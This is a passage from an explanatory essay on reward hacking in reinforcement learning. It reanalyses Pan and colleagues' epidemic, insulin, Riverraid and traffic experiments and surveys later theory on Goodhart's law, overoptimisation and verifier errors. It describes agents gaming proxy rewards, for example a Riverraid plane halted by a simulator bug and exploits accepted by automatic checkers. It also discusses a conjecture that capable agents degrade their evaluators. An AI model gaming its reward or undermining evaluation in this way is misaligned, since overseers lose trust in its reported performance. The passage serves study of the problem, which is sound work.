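The other epidemic proxy penalises health costs too lightly but still includes political cost. With this proxy, true reward did not fall as networks grew. Pan and colleagues don't explain this result, but the printed reward weights suggest the possible loss of true reward is limited, as it was with the acceleration proxy.

In a town of 1,000, ten critically ill patients lower the true reward by as much per day as the strictest stage does. Suppose the proxy halves the weight on health, so that it takes twenty patients to match the strictest stage. The agent then wrongly leaves the town open when strict rules would spare between ten and twenty people from critical illness, which lowers the true reward by at most about 0.1 a day. Tightening the rules once with nobody infected lowers it by 100 times as much, but this proxy gives the agent no reason to do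 that. The calculation is simplified, since an outbreak grows if the government leaves it alone.

### More insulin, less risk and a higher bill

In the diabetes simulator, the proxy is an index of health risk, and the true reward is the patient's expected cost, which covers insulin and emergency visits. Pan and colleagues found that agents with larger networks reduced the risk more but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall.

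They priced an emergency visit for dangerously low glucose at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 0.32 dollars. One averted visit therefore pays for

1,350 / 0.32 ≈ 4,219 units.

Suppose a larger network gives a patient ten more units of insulin a day than a smaller one. The extra insulin costs $3.20 a day, or $1,168 a year, and pays for itself only if it prevents a visit at least every 422 days. The larger networks' treatment cost more, so they must have given more than 4,219 extra units for each visit they prevented.

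The formulas that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill print show what this notion of cost leaves out. Each five-minute reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre adds

10 × 1,350 / (12 × 24 × 365) ≈ 0.13 dollars.

The denominator is the number of readings in a year, so a patient whose glucose was always too low would incur the cost of ten emergency visits a year. One low reading costs as much as 0.4 units of insulin. To offset their cost, the ten extra units a day would have to prevent about 25 low readings a day, or about two hours of low glucose. That would be difficult because insulin lowers glucose, so extra doses can reduce low readings only if the agent times them better.

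High glucose adds nothing to the cost. The health index treats it very differently:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²,

where b is the glucose reading. This is zero at about 139 and rises on both sides, to 25 at 70 and also at 280. A patient who stayed at 280 all day would therefore have a high health risk at every reading but incur no cost except for insulin. The only other term in the cost formula is an enormous penalty if the patient dies. A cost-minimising agent should thus give about as little insulin as will keep the patient alive.

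The health reward printed in the paper also penalises insulin, though Pan and colleagues describe their agent as concerned only with health. If they used this version, the agent had some incentive to give less insulin, but the larger networks still gave more.

### Why the decline was gradual

True reward fell with network size in the glucose case, but Pan and colleagues saw no phase transition. This is most likely because the agent chooses a dose from a continuous range and the cost of insulin is proportional to the dose. An agent can give slightly more insulin, which reduces the risk slightly and raises the cost slightly. Many treatments lie between a small network's and a large network's, and each can score slightly better on the proxy than the last, so an agent that moves only partway toward the large network's treatment adds only some of the extra cost.

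The proxy and true rewards both contain one abrupt term, the penalty for death. Because they share it, an agent can't gain under the proxy while incurring the penalty under the true reward.

### Which glucose reward is the true one?

Pan and colleagues justify their true reward from the point of view of a poorer patient, who may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. People who have trouble paying for insulin do face that choice. But if the larger network's treatment lowered the risk for a few dollars a day, many patients and most doctors would probably choose it and consider the "hacking" agent the better one.

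Later researchers mostly reversed the roles. Laidlaw and colleagues used health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy. So did Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used each reward as the true one in separate tests. For those tests, a language model turned the cost formula into instructions that a person might plausibly write. Its summary was "Spend the least amount of money possible while keeping the patient alive".

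The reversed experiment had a far worse outcome. Agents trained on cost scored about −599,000 on the health measure, roughly eight times as bad as the −72,600 scored by an imitation of a standard insulin controller. Agents trained on health scored −43,400. Laidlaw and colleagues also illustrate how a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the controller can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the shortfall builds up over time.

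This suggests that the choice of true reward affects the shape of the decline as well as the verdict. A small change in dose causes a small loss when cost is the true reward, but it can cause a large loss when health is. For agents trained on cost, a graph of health against network size might therefore drop sharply where the 2022 graph declines gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues used a single network size, so their results can't test this.

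The formal definition of hackability doesn't determine which reward is the true one either, because it is symmetric. If switching from one treatment to another raises the health reward and lowers the cost reward, switching back does the opposite. Each reward is therefore a hackable proxy for the other, and someone has to decide which one reflects what the patient wants.

### A pacifist flight in Riverraid

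Pan and colleagues tried two proxies in the Atari game Riverraid. One gives too little weight to smooth movement. True reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall when a single agent trained for longer.

The other proxy rewards the plane for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true reward is the game score. This proxy looks like a worse mistake than any in the epidemic or glucose cases, because it discourages shooting, which earns most of the points.

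Yet the two rewards rose together. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they also steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. If the checkpoints are the bridges across the river, two of them are worth more than 33 tankers, so an agent that flies well and rarely fires can easily outscore one that shoots at everything and soon crashes.

Some agents instead exploited a simulator bug that could halt the plane at the beginning of the level while the game continued to run. A plane that doesn't move can't hit the bank and has no need to shoot, so it earns a high pacifist reward. It also passes no checkpoints, so its game score is presumably low. This is reward hacking by any ordinary standard, although Pan and colleagues found no loss in this case. A few such agents might not change the trend across network sizes.

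### Why the outcomes differ

The 2022 paper classes three of these proxies as ontological errors: ignoring political cost, replacing cost with health risk and penalising shooting. As networks grew, true reward fell sharply in the epidemic, gradually in the glucose case and not at all in Riverraid. The kind of error is therefore a poor predictor of how true reward changes with network size.

The outcomes depend more on what an agent has to do to raise the proxy. In Riverraid, the most useful skill was steering, which keeps the plane alive and carries it past checkpoints. In the glucose case, reducing the risk took more insulin, and each extra unit added the same small amount to the bill. In the epidemic, the agent could improve health and the economy by tightening restrictions sooner. This brought no extra penalty as long as enough people were infected, but a very large one if the agent acted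 before infections reached the cut-off.

These explanations were made after the results were known, and they require knowledge of the true reward. They also depend on which strategies the agents happened to find. If the larger networks had all learned to halt the plane, the same pacifist proxy would probably have produced a sharp drop in score and a change in behaviour as obvious as that of the cars on the ramp.

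## Training time, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues found the five losses and four phase transitions by comparing networks of different sizes. Because size is an unreliable guide to capability, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

### Why network size is not enough

Their doubt about size came from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of design choices for algorithms such as PPO. The best width for the policy network depended on the environment, and a network that was too wide could do much worse than a narrower one. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 units per layer. Widening the critic did no apparent harm, and the best critic for the same task had 256 units per layer. The larger critics in the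 2022 experiment may therefore have mattered more than the larger policy networks.

Pan and colleagues also changed width and depth together, and these can have opposite effects. In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), performance improved as networks got wider and worsened as they got deeper. *RN-D* (2026) widened only the policy network of PPO agents, not the critic. On a simulated humanoid task, wider networks learned faster, but the widest sometimes ended up performing the same as narrower ones or slightly worse. Widening helped more consistently in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), where each increase improved the performance of a simulated walker that could observe only velocities, though by less each time.

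A fall in true reward as networks grow could therefore be partly due to how large networks train. That explanation would be less convincing if true reward also fell when the network stayed the same size and the agent became more capable in some other way.

### Longer training in Riverraid

Pan and colleagues studied training time by following an agent in Riverraid as it learned from the proxy that penalises jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but later the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

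An invented example shows how a single proxy can produce both stages. Suppose that learning not to crash adds 100 points to both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once the agent can fly, it can increase its proxy reward further only by swerving sharply. Each swerve earns 10 points, minus a penalty of 4 points under the proxy and 15 under the true reward, so it adds 6 points to the proxy reward and takes 5 from the true reward. Both rewards therefore rise while the agent learns to fly, but the true reward falls as the agent then learns to swerve.

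The table of nine results compares only agents at the end of training, across different sizes, so it lists this proxy as harmless. Even if every network had trained past its peak and lost true reward, a graph of true reward against network size could still be flat or rising. With this case included, at least six of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward along some measure of capability.

### Rounding the accelerator

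In the traffic simulator, the agent outputs an acceleration, which can be any number within a range. Pan and colleagues varied the action resolution by rounding this number to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, ε, before the car acted on it. A smaller ε gives finer control, as these invented outputs show.

| Agent's output (m/s²) | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
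| −0.62 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1.27 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If a car can accelerate or brake by up to 3 m/s², it has 7 possible accelerations when ε is 1, 13 when ε is 0.5 and 61 when ε is 0.1. Both finer sets include all 7 of the original values, so an agent with finer control can still drive exactly as one with coarser control does.

As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. Coarse actions usually do little harm when the reward ignores how hard the agent acts. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in simulated control tasks, and the policies in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) matched the best existing methods with only the two most extreme actions. But the true reward in traffic penalises acceleration, and finer control should help a car drive smoothly, so it is surprising that the coarse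 agents earned more true reward.

The agents with finer control may have found a strategy that coarse actions rule out, but the result could also come from small movements that coarse rounding removes. Suppose an agent's output wavers between 0.3 and −0.3. When ε is 1, both numbers round to 0 and the car keeps a steady speed. When ε is 0.1, the car keeps speeding up and slowing down, which lowers the true reward. A proxy that gives little weight to acceleration would hardly change. Researchers could test this explanation by coarsely rounding the actions of an agent trained with fine control, without retraining it. If this restored most of the lost true reward, small movements would be the likely cause.

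Finer control does not guarantee a more capable agent either, since more options can make learning harder. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compared agents that could choose among nine values for each control from the start with agents that began with three and gained the others during training. On a task with a four-legged walker, the agents that started with nine values averaged 818 points, and those that started with three averaged 927. The difference came from two of the five runs that started with nine values, which went badly. On two of the four tasks, the averages were nearly the same.

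### More testing in the epidemic

In the epidemic simulator, the agent has to judge the outbreak from test results. Pan and colleagues improved its observations by raising the rate of random testing in the town. They used the proxy that leaves out political cost.

A small calculation shows how much difference testing can make. Suppose five people in a town of 1,000 are infected and the tests make no errors. If each person has a 2% chance of a test on a given day, the chance of finding at least one of the five is

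1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

At a testing rate of 20%, the chance is 67%, and at 50% it is 97%. With little testing, the agent may not learn of an outbreak until it has grown well beyond five people.

With more testing, the proxy reward hardly changed and the true reward fell slightly. An agent that learns of an outbreak sooner can tighten the rules sooner, when the political penalty is higher. But more testing could also increase the true reward, because an agent that knows nobody is infected has less reason to tighten the rules. These effects would partly cancel out, which may be why the true reward fell only slightly.

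### A weaker claim than the abstract suggests

Pan and colleagues marked phase transitions only along network size, but readers of their 2022 abstract can easily conclude that the sharp drops appeared along all four measures of capability. In the abstract, they list all four measures (an earlier workshop version leaves out training time), then state that more capable agents often achieve higher proxy reward and lower true reward, and that they found phase transitions, which they describe as capability thresholds.

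| What improved | Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Riverraid | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Action resolution | Traffic | Roughly constant | Falls |
| Amount of testing | Epidemic | Hardly changes | Falls slightly |

Only the later part of the Riverraid experiment showed the proxy reward rising while the true reward fell. In the other two experiments, the more capable agents earned less true reward but not noticeably more proxy reward. These results do not clearly count as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which requires the proxy reward to rise.

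The proxy reward may have risen too little to see. In the epidemic simulation, raising the stage once with two people infected lowers the true reward as much as spending 36 days at the strictest stage, so an agent could give up a lot of true reward for a tiny gain in proxy reward. But the curves would look the same if the extra capability had harmful side effects and didn't raise the proxy reward, as in the example of the wavering car.

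The three experiments support the claim that a more capable agent can earn less true reward, even when the network stays the same size. They don't show that the drop is sudden. Each covers only one simulator, so they can't show how common the drop is.

### Is capability one quantity?

Pan and colleagues treat network size, action resolution, observation quality and training time as measures of one quantity, but only the first three change which policies an agent could adopt in principle. A larger network can usually imitate a smaller one by leaving its extra units unused, an agent with finer actions can keep to the coarse ones, and an agent with more test results can ignore some of them. Longer training only affects which of the available policies the agent finds.

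*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models. It proves that if one set of policies contains another, the proxy can overstate the true reward by at least as much in the larger set. But a given training method may never find the policy where the overstatement is largest, so a larger network or finer actions can increase the possible damage without increasing the actual damage.

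The measures might still share a common scale. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, built one for network size and training time. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least computation that any network in the same family would need to reach the same score. In video games and a digit-recognition task, they found that intrinsic performance I approximately followed

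I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of weights, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. For example, set N_c and E_c to 0.5, both α's to 1 and β to 0.5. A network of size 3 that trains for 3 units of time then has an intrinsic performance of 9, and so does a network of size 2 that trains for 6. The smaller network makes up for its size with twice as much training.

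However, Hilton and colleagues worked with a single reward, and on their scale any two agents with the same score have the same capability. If the scale were applied to the proxy reward in the traffic and epidemic experiments, the agents with finer actions or more testing would count as roughly equal to the others, even though they earned less true reward. The proxy score therefore did not capture whatever changed in those agents.

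Research on language models has faced a similar difficulty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a common measure of how hard reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling optimise. The statistical distance between the original and the optimised model was a poor measure, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a similar gain. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak on the stand-in for true reward.

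Increasing a model's size sometimes has a similar effect to increasing the amount of training or optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), small models and models that could move only a little from their starting point both relied more on answer length. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the peak in the score from independent judges did not come consistently earlier or later as size increased. It came at step 250 for a model with 7 billion weights, step 200 for one with 14 billion and step 400 for one with 32 billion.

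### Varying two measures at once

Pan and colleagues changed one measure at a time, so their results can't show whether one kind of capability can replace another. Researchers could test this on the highway merge by training networks of several sizes, saving each agent at many points during training, and recording its two rewards and whether it stops cars on the ramp.

Small networks could plausibly learn to stop their cars too if trained for longer, since stopping a car takes very few weights. The threshold in network size would then depend on how long the experimenters trained the networks. If the small networks kept merging however long they trained, longer training would not be a substitute for a larger network.

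The same data would allow a stricter comparison between agents that reached the same proxy reward in different ways, such as a small network after long training and a large one after short training. If such pairs always had the same true reward, the proxy reward would be enough to summarise both measures of capability. But if one agent merged and the other stopped its cars, any account of the threshold would have to treat the two measures separately.

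Saving agents during training takes much less computation than training a new one for every combination. But the best learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each update, can depend on both network size and the planned length of training. Hilton and colleagues saved agents from single runs to limit computation, and warned that this made their fitted exponents uncertain. If the learning rate suits only some of the networks, a threshold could appear at the wrong size. Each combination would also need several runs, because a few failures can shift an average considerably, as they did for the four-legged walkers.

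## Why a small gain in capability can cause a large loss

Training compares policies by proxy reward alone. When two very different policies have almost the same proxy reward, a slight gain in capability can change which one the agent adopts, even if their true rewards differ greatly. A model with only two policies shows how this produces a sudden loss.

### Two policies and a tie

In this example with invented numbers, an agent with capability c adopts whichever of two policies earns the higher proxy reward. The intended policy earns 6 + 0.5c in both proxy reward and true reward. The exploit earns a proxy reward of 2 + 1.5c but a true reward of only 1. A more capable agent earns more proxy reward from either policy, but the gain is larger for the exploit.

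| c | Intended policy, both rewards | Exploit, proxy reward | Agent's proxy reward | Agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 7.95 | 7.85 | 7.95 | 7.95 |
| 4.1 | 8.05 | 8.15 | 8.15 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

At c = 4, both policies have a proxy reward of 8, and the agent switches to the exploit. Its proxy reward does not jump, although it rises three times as fast above this point. Its true reward falls from 8 to 1. The size of this loss does not depend on the proxy reward gained by switching, which is zero at c = 4.

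The position of the threshold depends heavily on how fast the exploit improves. If the intended policy earns a + bc and the exploit earns p + qc, they tie at

c = (a − p) / (q − b),

which here is 4 / 1. If the exploit gained 1.1 per unit of capability instead of 1.5, the threshold would move from 4 to about 6.7. If it gained 0.6, the threshold would be 40. A later switch also costs more in this model, because the intended policy has had longer to improve.

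The loss is sudden because there is no good policy between the two. Choosing between them at random, as with a car that stops on the ramp in only some runs, never earns a higher proxy reward than the better of the two. Suppose instead that the agent chooses an amount x of some behaviour, such as extra insulin, with a proxy reward of 8 + cx − x² and a true reward of 8 − x. The proxy reward is highest at x = c/2, where the true reward is 8 − c/2. The true reward then declines steadily as c rises, because a slightly more capable agent has a slightly different best policy.

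### When the exploit is out of reach

So far, every agent could have adopted the exploit, but the less capable ones had a better option. Suppose instead that agents below c = 6 cannot reach the exploit, perhaps because they never find it during training. An agent then keeps the intended policy even past c = 4, where the two policies tie. At c = 6 it switches to the exploit, which raises its proxy reward from 9 to 11 and lowers its true reward from 9 to 1.

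This version fits the 2022 results better. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward rises rapidly at the critical threshold while the true reward drops rapidly, whereas a tie produces only a steeper slope in the proxy. But the two versions are hard to tell apart when the agents differ widely in capability. If researchers had trained agents only at c = 0, 3 and 6 in the first version, the proxy rewards would be 6, 7.5 and 11, which could easily look like a sudden rise. Training more agents close to the threshold would help distinguish the two versions.

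Reinforcement learning agents sometimes find much better policies suddenly. Skalse and colleagues note that training often settles on a policy well short of the best, so better optimisation can change behaviour unexpectedly. They mention an agent that learned to cartwheel in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

An agent that hasn't found an exploit can keep behaving well even after the proxy begins to favour the exploit. At c = 5, the intended policy earns 8.5 on the proxy and the exploit would earn 9.5. Longer training, a better algorithm or anything else that helped the agent search could then make it switch to the exploit, even if its network stayed the same size. Skalse and colleagues are particularly concerned about simple policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, because an agent may learn these first and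 lead its designers to trust the proxy.

### How randomness smooths the switch

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proved more generally that the best score can change continuously while the best policy changes suddenly. If no reward for a single step changes by more than δ, the value of the best policy changes by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But the best policy can change abruptly wherever two actions tie for best. Xu changes the reward and keeps the environment the same, whereas here capability changes how much each policy earns, but a tie has the same effect in both cases.

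Xu also proved that an added reward for randomness, called entropy regularisation, makes the policy change continuously. The agent then picks the better option more often instead of always. In the two-policy model, the exploit's proxy reward minus the intended policy's is c − 4, so an agent of this kind picks the exploit with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 4)/τ)),

where τ sets the amount of randomness. The table gives the expected true reward.

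| c | No randomness | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 8 or 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The drop is still steep if there is a little randomness in the agent's choices. More randomness turns it into a gradual decline that begins before c reaches 2, because the agent already sometimes picks the exploit.

This kind of randomness does not remove the jump if the agent cannot use the exploit below c = 6. Once the exploit becomes available, its proxy reward is already 2 higher, so an agent with τ = 1 picks it 88% of the time. The expected true reward immediately falls from 9 to about 2. Xu's continuity result doesn't apply because the set of available policies has changed. The average would fall smoothly only if the exploit became available gradually, for example if a growing share of training runs found it,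 though each run would still end with one policy or the other.

True reward declined gradually as network size grew in glucose control, the only simulator where Pan and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness. The algorithm may have contributed to the gradual decline, but the cost of insulin can explain it on its own. Soft actor-critic also randomizes each dose, which is different from choosing randomly between whole strategies.

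### Policies as points in a polytope

Real agents have far more than two policies to choose from. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of what happens when an agent moves among them. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Their account represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. Two states with two actions each give a polygon, and ten states with four actions each give a 30-dimensional polytope. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

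Each reward function is a direction through the polytope, and training on the proxy resembles steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, the agent moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it turns and moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward.

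A two-dimensional example uses coordinates x and y measured from the starting policy. The proxy reward is y and the true reward is y + x, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. The polygon runs from x = −4 to x = 4, and its upper edge is the line y = 4 − x/2.

The agent first moves up from (0, 0) to (0, 4), and both rewards rise from 0 to 4. At the edge, it can gain more proxy reward only by sliding up and left to the corner at (−4, 6), which raises the proxy reward from 4 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 2.

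If the true reward were y + 0.4x, which is closer to the proxy, it would keep rising along the edge after the turn, from 4 to 4.4. In this example the true reward falls after the turn if its angle to the proxy is more than about 27 degrees, which is also the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the edge. The agent may meet many faces before it reaches the best corner, and at each one it may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Later segments are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so a decline in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

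Distances in the polytope can be deceptive, because a small change in an agent's action probabilities can move it a long way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that total reward is a rational function of the policy, a ratio of polynomials, even though it is linear in the occupancy measure. For example, suppose that in each time step a moving car has probability p of stopping for good. With a discount factor γ, the share of discounted time it spends stopped is

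γp / (1 − γ + γp).

If γ is 0.99, raising p from 0.1% to 1% raises this share from 9% to about 50%. If γ is 0.5, the same change raises it only from 0.1% to 1%. Small changes can therefore matter much more when the agent's decisions have long-lasting effects. This may be one reason Karwowski and colleagues found the loss of true reward less severe for short-sighted agents, which discount the future heavily.

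### A drop in about a fifth of cases

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated transitions between states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. For each proxy, they computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

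This figure counts any loss, however small, and it does not estimate how often real proxies fail, since designers do not draw their rewards at random. It also can't show how often the losses are abrupt, because the main measure is the difference between the highest true reward on the curve and the final one. A sudden drop and a slow decline of the same size therefore get the same score. Both methods of setting the optimisation pressure make the agent more or less random, which smooths the curves as τ does in the two-policy model.

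The experiment used exact calculations instead of neural networks, so unstable or difficult training cannot have caused the declines. Better optimisation of a wrong reward was enough to cause them.

### Stopping before the turn

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. A designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training then ends at the first step for which

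(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector).

The distance is between occupancy measures, and the length is that of the reward vector's projection onto the polytope's dimensions. No true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen up to that point, but at least one could fall beyond it.

In the polygon, the proxy vector has length 1. Proxy reward rises by 1 per unit of distance along the first segment and by about 0.45 along the sloping edge. When θ is 45 degrees, sin θ is about 0.71, which is more than 0.45, so training stops at the edge and the agent keeps its true reward of 4. When θ is 20 degrees, sin θ is only 0.34, so training continues, because every true reward within 20 degrees of the proxy still rises along the edge.

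The rule is cautious because it has to protect every true reward the designer considers possible. If the true reward in the example were y − x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, it would rise from 4 to 10 along the edge, but the rule would still stop at 4.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments but lost a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the randomly generated environments to about 44% in a grid with a cliff, where a slip carries a large penalty. Individual results ranged from a gain of 62% to a loss of 100%. The rule gives no guarantee if θ is too small, and the occupancy measures are hard to estimate in large environments.

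### A turn is not a jump

In the polygon, true reward falls steadily after a turn in a single optimisation path, as the agent passes through every point between (0, 4) and (−4, 6). The geometry does not make this part of the path short or fast to cross, though a training algorithm might happen to cross it quickly.

A jump between optimal policies needs a different kind of change, such as a change in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is y + mx instead of y, and each agent finds the best corner for a different m. For m slightly below 0.5, the best corner is on the left, at (−4, 6). For m slightly above 0.5, it is on the right, at (4, 2). At m = 0.5, both corners have a proxy reward of 4. As m passes 0.5, the best proxy reward changes continuously, but the true reward jumps from 2 to 6. Karwowski and colleagues show the same effect in an environment with two states and two actions, where the policy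 "snaps to a different endpoint" at a critical angle between the rewards.

In the 2022 experiments on network size, however, the proxy did not rotate. All networks in a case had the same reward and environment, so they shared the same polytope and best corner. A jump between fully trained networks must therefore come from how much of the polytope each could represent or reach. If a larger network could reach a distant corner that a smaller one couldn't, the result would resemble the version of the two-policy model where the exploit is out of reach. A drop could also come from a turn, if smaller networks stopped earlier on a similar path. Giving an agent finer actions or better observations, by contrast, changes the polytope.

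The theorem behind the stopping rule applies to any two policies, so we can also use it to compare a small agent with a large one. When their policies tie exactly on proxy reward, switching from the small agent's policy to the large one's covers some distance but gains no proxy reward. The switch therefore fails the test for any θ above zero, which means it would lower some true reward very close to the proxy. When the small agent can't reach the exploit, the switch does increase proxy reward, and it could pass the test if θ were small and the gain were large enough for the distance moved. The true reward then could not fall as long as it was within θ of the proxy.

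### Theories that predict a turning point

Several newer theories use the word "threshold" or describe a reversal from benefit to harm, but do not imply a sudden drop. For example, Khalaf and colleagues prove that in best-of-n sampling, true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The proof treats the original model's proxy scores as evenly spread between 0 and 1. It also requires that raising n shifts the chosen answers towards higher scores in a regular way, and that true reward has an upper limit.

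An invented example shows why the curve bends instead of breaking. Suppose an answer's true reward equals its proxy score up to 0.95, but is zero above that because the top 5% of answers exploit the scorer. With n answers to choose from, the expected true reward is

n / (n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1).

| n | Chance that the chosen answer is an exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
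| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.07 |

The true reward of a single answer drops abruptly at a score of 0.95, but the expected true reward has a smooth peak at n = 4. The peak is smooth because increasing n makes an exploit gradually more likely.

Related work studies extreme optimisation by treating the proxy as the goal plus an error. It compares the tails of the goal and the error, which describe how often very large values occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results. If the goal has the heavier tail, selecting for very high proxy scores still brings good outcomes. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these outcomes without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. The definitions concern the eventual effect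 of selecting ever higher scores, so they do not specify where harm begins or how quickly it grows.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a single path through training instead. They consider language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the proxy reward is p and the true reward is p(1 − q). In their idealised version of training, which follows the exact gradient in continuous time, the proxy always rises or stays level. The true reward falls whenever

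p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p).

For example, if p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 35%, the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 45.5%.

Wrong answers that the checker accepts can also reinforce themselves. Moya and colleagues split the growth of q into two parts. One depends on whether learning to give correct answers also favours exploits, and it can be positive or negative. The other is never negative and grows with q, because exploits supply a larger part of the training signal as they become more common. If the first part is zero and everything else stays constant, q grows at a rate

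k q²(1 − q),

where k is a constant. Starting from 1%, it takes about 92/k units of time for q to reach 10%, but only another 13/k to reach 90%. On a graph this could easily look like a threshold, though the equation contains no jump. The real quantities change during training, so Moya and colleagues do not claim that growth must continue. Their time axis is training, and the theory does not predict how the outcome depends on the size of the model.

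### Capable agents and a proxy with too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the question of capability. They consider proxies that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them, and ask how much information about the true reward a safe proxy needs. For an agent that always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, the minimum number of bits is

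(1/a) × D(V, v).

Here V is the true reward needed for safety, and a is the chance that a capable agent achieves the most achievable outcome when it aims for it. The number v is slightly above the expected true reward from optimising an unrelated goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V and v.

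If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A designer could supply that, so the argument for catastrophe depends on much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choice is impossible.

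The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward for one outcome doesn't help predict the reward for any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to most others. A second version allows similar outcomes to be grouped under one reward, but the rewards for different groups must still be independent. In practice, the amount of information a safe proxy needs depends largely on how well an agent can generalise from the preferences it has seen.

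A further result, called Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. Some proxy, combined with some limited amount of optimisation, will do better than the best policy chosen with no information, however few bits the designer can provide. This requires that the policies that look equally good in advance differ in how good they actually are. The theorem establishes that a helpful proxy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular designer's proxy will help.

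Together these results suggest that true reward first rises with capability and later falls, but they do not imply that the fall is sudden. In the proof, the limited agent's probability of choosing each policy changes smoothly as optimisation increases, so its expected true reward does too. The agent also chooses only among the policies that look best in advance. The two results therefore describe the ends of one curve only if those policies include the fully capable agent's policy, as they would if all policies looked equally good in advance.

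### A threshold for degrading the evaluator

Wang and Huang (2026) propose a capability threshold in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent divides a budget of effort, B, among aspects of quality, and an evaluator measures only some of them. They first prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects at every budget, so this result involves no threshold.

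They then conjecture that above some budget B*, the agent also spends effort making its work harder to evaluate. Ordinary work brings a better return at low budgets, but the return on additional work falls as the budget grows, until degrading the evaluation becomes worthwhile. Their argument assumes that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents become more capable, and that agents can deliberately make it worse. It remains a conjecture partly because they have not proved that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation keeps rising with the budget.
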